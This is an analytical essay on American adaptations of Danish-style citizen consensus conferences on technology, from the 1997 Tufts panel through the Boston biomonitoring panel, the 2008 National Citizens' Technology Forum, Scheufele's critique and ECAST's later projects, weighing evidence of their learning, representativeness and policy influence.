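The panel inspired a smaller one in Canada. In March 1998, students at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, organised a panel on whether the university should require every student to have a laptop. Faculty, staff and students made up the lay panel, and six undergraduates in a science and technology policy course served as the experts. The Co-Intelligence Institute gives the budget as $1,825, including $775 in fees for the panelists and $350 for food, since the panel met over dinner.

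The McMaster panel criticised compulsory laptops, which Acadia University in Nova Scotia had already introduced, and proposed other ways to achieve the same goals. Unlike the Tufts panel, it had a narrow question and a decision that one institution could make. But its members came from a university and its experts were students, so it is weak evidence of how the general public would judge a technical subject.

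### Sclove's verdict

Sclove wrote that the Tufts panel "decisively proves the sceptics wrong", referring to people who said the Danish method could never work in the United States. One successful panel is enough to refute that claim. All fifteen panelists attended both preparatory weekends and the forum, despite the snow, and they agreed on a statement.

A more moderate sceptic could accept all this but doubt that the method would work widely. The students called about 1,000 numbers to find 125 possible panelists, and the organisers then needed posters and community contacts to complete a group of fifteen. The panel shows only that the organisers could find enough willing people in one large metropolitan area, and that those people kept their commitment when paid.

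Sclove's claim about competence is harder to check. He reported that the panelists' questions were sometimes more technical than the experts' testimony, and he thought that by the end they knew more about telecommunications than the average member of Congress who voted on it. But nobody tested the panelists or the members of Congress. Guston's figures are based on what the panelists believed they had learned when asked more than half a year later. There was no test beforehand and no comparison group. People who have spent seven days on a project are likely to say they got something out of it. One of the organisers remarked that it would be "hard to be involved in the process and learn nothing".

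For the same reason, the trial could not show that Americans deliberated as successfully as Europeans, which was the first aim in the grant record. That would have required a common measure, such as having independent specialists rate Danish and American reports without knowing which was which. The second aim was a process that others could easily make part of policy-making, and this seemed less achievable after Guston's interviews.

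The best-supported part of Sclove's verdict is that people of different races, ages and education could work together and agree. The breadth of the topic may have helped, because it is easier to agree that the Internet should protect privacy than on a particular rule for doing so. On computers in schools, the panelists never had to decide between experts who disagreed, and Sclove acknowledged that nobody can know whether a more balanced set of experts would have led them to different conclusions.

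## Later American panels, 2002 to 2010 and after

By 2010, Sclove had counted at least 16 American adaptations of European participatory methods, starting with the Tufts panel. Fourteen used the consensus conference model. Universities ran nearly all of them as research and demonstration projects, and most had no ties to a government body that could act on the results.

According to CSPO, Sclove initiated only two of these events, the Tufts panel and a 2002 scenario workshop in Lowell, Massachusetts. Seventy Lowell residents, including officials, business people and technical experts, spent two days criticising experts' visions of a greener city and drawing up their own plans. They also considered questions from Sclove's work, such as whether a technology would change how often people met. The mayor and city planners were eager to use the results, but Sclove does not report whether they did.

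World Wide Views on Global Warming, which Sclove helped organise, moved further from the Danish model. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed and voted on the same questions. Among the American participants, 87 percent wanted developed countries to cut emissions to at least 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020. In Dover's *In Copenhagen, the People's Voice on Climate Change*, Sclove contrasted the results with a recent poll that found Americans becoming less worried about climate change. He attributed the difference to the day of learning and discussion, but it could also reflect who agreed to attend.

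Other groups organised the remaining panels described here. A panel on genetically modified food met in New Hampshire on 7–9 February 2002. A nanotechnology panel in Madison, Wisconsin, reported in April 2005, and its organisers then gave members and other residents ways to stay involved with the issue.

Santa Clara University held a twelve-member panel on broadband while Silicon Valley and San Francisco were deciding how to build and price public networks. The organisers deliberately included people from groups with poor access to broadband, whereas the Danish Board avoided panelists with a particular interest in the topic. The panel wanted those groups to get free or discounted service with the same speed, privacy and security as full-paying households. This specifically answered a question that cities were facing, which the Tufts panel had not managed to do. Sclove's list of eleven universities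 with experience of such projects omits Santa Clara, so his count may be too low.

### The Boston panel on biomonitoring, 2006

Biomonitoring means measuring chemicals in human tissues and fluids. In 2006 California passed the first law setting up a state biomonitoring programme, and the National Research Council (NRC), which produces expert reports for the US government, published a two-year study of the subject. That autumn, the Boston University School of Public Health asked 15 lay people for their views on biomonitoring.

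The organisers described the project in *A New Spin on Research Translation* (Nelson, Scammell and colleagues, 2008). They advertised in newspapers and online, received 65 completed questionnaires and chose a panel that matched Boston's population in age, sex, race and income. The panel included a truck driver, an attorney, a manager at a drug company and an employee of a youth detention centre. The budget was about $75,000, or $5,000 per panelist. Scammell (2007) explained that the organisers had a stake in the topic because scientists in their department carried out biomonitoring studies. But the seven-member steering committee also included people from government, industry and advocacy groups.

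The panel met over three weekends. To test for agreement, the facilitators asked members to close their eyes and hold up one to four fingers, with one meaning enthusiastic support and four blocking the decision. Closing their eyes made it harder for people to copy the majority. When members could not agree on a point, they left it out of their statement. Unlike many Danish statements, it therefore does not show where members disagreed.

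The panelists supported biomonitoring but wanted people from affected communities on the boards that oversee it. They thought participants should choose whether to receive their own results. They also wanted action to reduce exposure to any chemical whose levels were rising in the population, even before scientists knew whether it was harmful.

According to Nelson and colleagues, two of the panel's ideas were new. The first was a law to keep biomonitoring results out of people's medical records unless they gave permission. Panelists feared that an insurer or employer might use a result against someone, perhaps years later, after new research had shown that a chemical was dangerous. They took the idea from the way genetic and AIDS tests were treated, so only its application to biomonitoring was new.

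The panel also hoped the data would encourage companies to develop safer chemicals. This idea emerged after some members kept proposing solutions to pollution without linking them to biomonitoring, and the facilitators challenged them to make the connection. Sclove wrote that academic researchers later judged the suggestion "novel and important", but that phrase comes from the organisers' own paper.

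Sclove compared the panel's statement with the NRC study to see whether the Danish genome panel's attention to ethics was peculiar to Denmark. The NRC did better than OTA had in 1988, because it discussed ethics throughout its report. But on several ethical questions the NRC committee called for more research or left the judgment to others, while the lay panel gave an opinion. Sclove also thought the committee was more concerned with preventing public alarm than with reducing exposure. That seems a little unfair, because in their chapter on communication the National Academies describe it as at least a two-way conversation and say scientists are not the only people who can interpret the data.

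The comparison supports Sclove's claim that American lay people will make moral judgments about a technical subject, but it is weaker evidence that their report was better. A committee of scientists has no special authority to decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves, so the NRC committee may have been right to leave that question open. The two groups were also connected through Thomas Burke, who chaired the NRC committee and sat on the lay panel's steering committee. He generously told the panelists that his committee "didn't do as much work in two years as you did in two months".

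Officials took more notice of this panel than of the one at Tufts. Organisers of workshops on California's new programme used the panel's statement to explain biomonitoring to lay people. A toxicologist in New Hampshire said that the statement affirmed his programme's commitment to giving participants their results. An official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) quoted it in talks, and the CDC later commissioned research on public perceptions of biomonitoring.

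None of this clearly meets Guston's test of an actual impact, and he had not found one in 1997 either. New Hampshire was already committed to reporting results, and Nelson and colleagues do not show that the panel caused the CDC to commission its research. They thought the panel might have had more influence with a formal relationship to policy-makers.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008

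In March 2008 the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University ran six panels at once to make up for the small size of a single panel. The subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to increase people's abilities. The 74 panelists met in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the design and results.

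Everyone received a 61-page background paper, which included fictional scenes about a brain chip that loads information while its owner rests and a system that identifies people from DNA in sewage. Each group met for a weekend. During the month, all six groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they typed comments and questioned experts. The groups then met separately for a second weekend and wrote six reports. The forum cost about $500,000, or roughly $6,700 per panelist, not counting research about the forum itself.

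The range of experts was narrow. All five worked at universities, three of them at universities that were hosting a panel. They covered neuroscience, nanotechnology, regulation and ethics, but none represented a company, a trade union or a patients' group, whereas some experts at a Danish conference would have.

Panelists needed Internet access, although organisers could arrange for them to use a library. They received $500 at the end, or about $10 an hour if each weekend day lasted eight hours. The payment may have helped people on lower incomes take part, since 30 percent of panelists had household incomes below $35,000. But 31 percent had been to graduate school, compared with 9 percent of the population, and only 9 percent were Republicans, compared with 27 percent nationally.

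#### Changes of opinion

In the best-known result, the share of panelists who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancing human abilities would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. In NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, Cobb said that the panelists had become "more worried and cautious" about the benefits. But answers to a second question, about the technologies themselves, showed a different pattern.

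| Panelists' answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of human enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| Thought the benefits of the technologies would exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
| Thought the benefits and risks would be equal | 16% | 23% |
| Thought the risks would exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Had no opinion on the benefits and risks | 55% | 3% |
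| Were worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Were hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |

On the second question, the share who expected more benefit than risk doubled, because most panelists had started with no opinion. Among those with an opinion, that share fell only slightly, from 51 to 47 percent, while the share who expected more risk than benefit rose from 13 to 29 percent. Many people formed an opinion for the first time, and those opinions were divided, so it is misleading to say simply that deliberation turned people against the technologies.

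#### Learning and group pressure

The forum produced better evidence of learning than the Tufts panel, because the organisers tested the panelists before and after. The average score rose from 4 to 5.3 correct answers out of 6. When the scoring also rewarded certainty in a correct answer, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0 on a scale from −6 to +12. These results show that the panelists learned, but also that much of the improvement was in confidence. Six factual questions cannot measure whether someone can weigh a difficult policy.

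Hamlett and colleagues also looked for group pressure, which can lead people to sign a report they privately reject. About 81 percent of panelists endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, and only 3 percent objected to many points. These answers are good evidence against hidden dissent, but they can't rule out that a confident majority changed some panelists' minds without offering good reasons, because those panelists would sincerely endorse the report.

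All six groups doubted that existing regulation was adequate, and five wanted research on treating disease to take priority over enhancement. This agreement partly addresses the concern that a single panel's conclusions depend on who its members are. However, the groups had read the same paper, questioned the same experts and talked to one another online, so their reports were not independent.

The online sessions made a national forum affordable, but the panelists did not much like them. The share preferring to meet face to face rose from 33 to 70 percent, while the share preferring to talk online fell from 18 to 3 percent. Philbrick and Barandiaran, who had both helped run the Californian group, still considered the forum proof that the method could work across the country and was compatible with American political norms (*The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2009).

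#### The panelists' view of their influence

The panelists felt more competent to discuss such issues afterward but less able to affect political outcomes. Hamlett and colleagues reported this decline in the body of their paper, but their summary mentioned only "increased feelings of efficacy". Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that most participants regarded the forum as a research project and did not expect it to have much political effect. Delborne had himself helped run the Wisconsin group.

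The panelists had reason to be doubtful. According to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the event, recruiters had told people that the forum would produce recommendations for policy-makers, but it had no formal or direct link to policy-makers' decisions. Guston directed the centre that organised the forum. After the Tufts panel, he had warned against holding more panels without planning for an impact.

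### Scheufele's criticism

Dietram Scheufele, a professor of science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that panels like these were the wrong tool for public debate. He argued in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011) that a small group of volunteers can never represent public opinion, and that talkative or educated members may dominate the discussion. He added that careful moderation makes the event artificial, so it shows little about how people discuss technology elsewhere. He also feared that panels would widen the gap in knowledge between educated people, who attend, and everyone else.

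Much of Scheufele's evidence comes from other kinds of meeting. At an American deliberative poll in 1996, 300 of the 869 people interviewed attended, and they were more interested in politics than those who stayed away. The five most outspoken members of each discussion group made more than half the comments, while the five quietest made less than 8 percent. A consensus conference gives a facilitator more time to draw out quiet members, but nobody could say whether consensus conferences did better because, as Scheufele pointed out, very few researchers had systematically analysed the conversation at any such meeting.

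Another of his examples arguably favours lay panels. When the Department of Homeland Security was choosing a site for a biological research facility, its ratings of local acceptance reflected visible opposition rather than the higher level of support that surveys found. Organisers choose the members of a lay panel, which prevents opponents from filling it as they can an open meeting.

Scheufele's criticism is stronger on representation. Hamlett and colleagues called their results a "truly national" assessment by the public, which is hard to defend with so few Republicans taking part. The Boston organisers had been more careful, and wrote that their panel was meant to bring out concerns that exist among members of the public, not to represent the public as a whole.

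An unrepresentative panel can still start a public debate, but only if the public hears about it. Scheufele searched American newspapers from 1992 to 2009 for reports of public meetings on science and technology, including consensus conferences. He grouped the papers by circulation and found an average of fewer than twenty reports a year in each group. Local news may have spread in ways his search missed, but there is little sign that the panels started a national debate.

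Scheufele preferred long-term efforts that give a wide public balanced information through the media, the Internet and everyday conversation. He praised a National Academy of Engineering campaign that tested messages meant to attract more women and minority students to the profession. Such a campaign can reach far more people than a panel. But testing which messages appeal to people does not show what they would want after hearing the arguments, which is what a lay panel is meant to find out.

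### Attempts to connect panels to government

Before the 2008 forum, Congress had mentioned the method in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The act called for regular public discussions "through mechanisms such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events", as quoted by Scheufele. This wording let an agency choose an educational event and never convene a lay panel. A House committee had heard a suggestion in 2003 to make more use of citizen panels, but it is unclear whether the Loka Institute had any part in the clause.

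A slide in Guston's *Arizona Institute for Nanoelectronics* (2008) lists public input among the duties of the research programme that the Act set up to study nanotechnology's effects on society. This helps explain why Guston's centre, which the National Science Foundation funded, held the 2008 forum. Federal policy thus funded research on lay panels, but no official was waiting for their advice.

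The forum's organisers later briefed Congress. In 2009 John Kerry introduced a Senate bill that would have required "deliberative public input in decision-making processes" on nanotechnology. Citing Guston, one of the organisers, Sclove wrote that the forum may have influenced this wording, but the bill did not become law.

In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove considered two ways to organise panels on a permanent basis. Congress could revive OTA and require it to involve citizens. This would need funding but no new law, because the Act that created OTA was still in force. Alternatively, independent organisations could form a network called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). Universities would develop and evaluate methods, science museums would host the public, and policy institutes would take the results to officials. Sclove thought the network more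 promising in the short run because it didn't need congressional approval, though he admitted it would have to work harder to get politicians' attention.

ECAST began in April 2010, with the Loka Institute among its five founders. It did not need a vote in Congress, but it still needed money. In *Technology Assessment and Public Participation*, a progress report by ECAST members, Worthington, Cavalier and colleagues (2012) recalled that officials at the White House and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, welcomed the idea, but that federal funding was "a non-starter" during a recession and a period of political polarisation.

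ECAST's early trials included a version of the consensus conference for high-school students around Washington. The students discussed synthetic biology and geoengineering with one another and with experts online, then presented recommendations at mock hearings. ECAST's first large project was the American part of World Wide Views on Biodiversity on 15 September 2012. About 100 people at each of four American sites spent the day discussing questions set for 25 countries, as well as what the United States should do.

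People on the political left were again over-represented. Worthington and colleagues acknowledged that this had probably made the results more favourable to government action. They considered it a sign of success that delegates and others at the United Nations biodiversity summit took 3,000 copies of the results. This does not show that any government changed its position.

Sclove put the cost of World Wide Views on Global Warming, a one-day event, at about $900 per participant, compared with $18,000 for a typical European consensus conference. But he had criticised another one-day format, the 21st Century Town Meeting, for leaving less time to learn and giving participants little part in framing the questions, and the same criticism applies to World Wide Views.

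At an ECAST forum on extreme weather in 2017, more than 70 Phoenix residents worked through options for their city while local and state officials moved between the tables, as described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids?* The residents had a direct chance to be heard by officials, which the 2008 panelists had lacked, though attending did not commit the officials to act. ECAST took up genetically engineered algae in 2018, and in 2019 it announced an international project on driverless vehicles.
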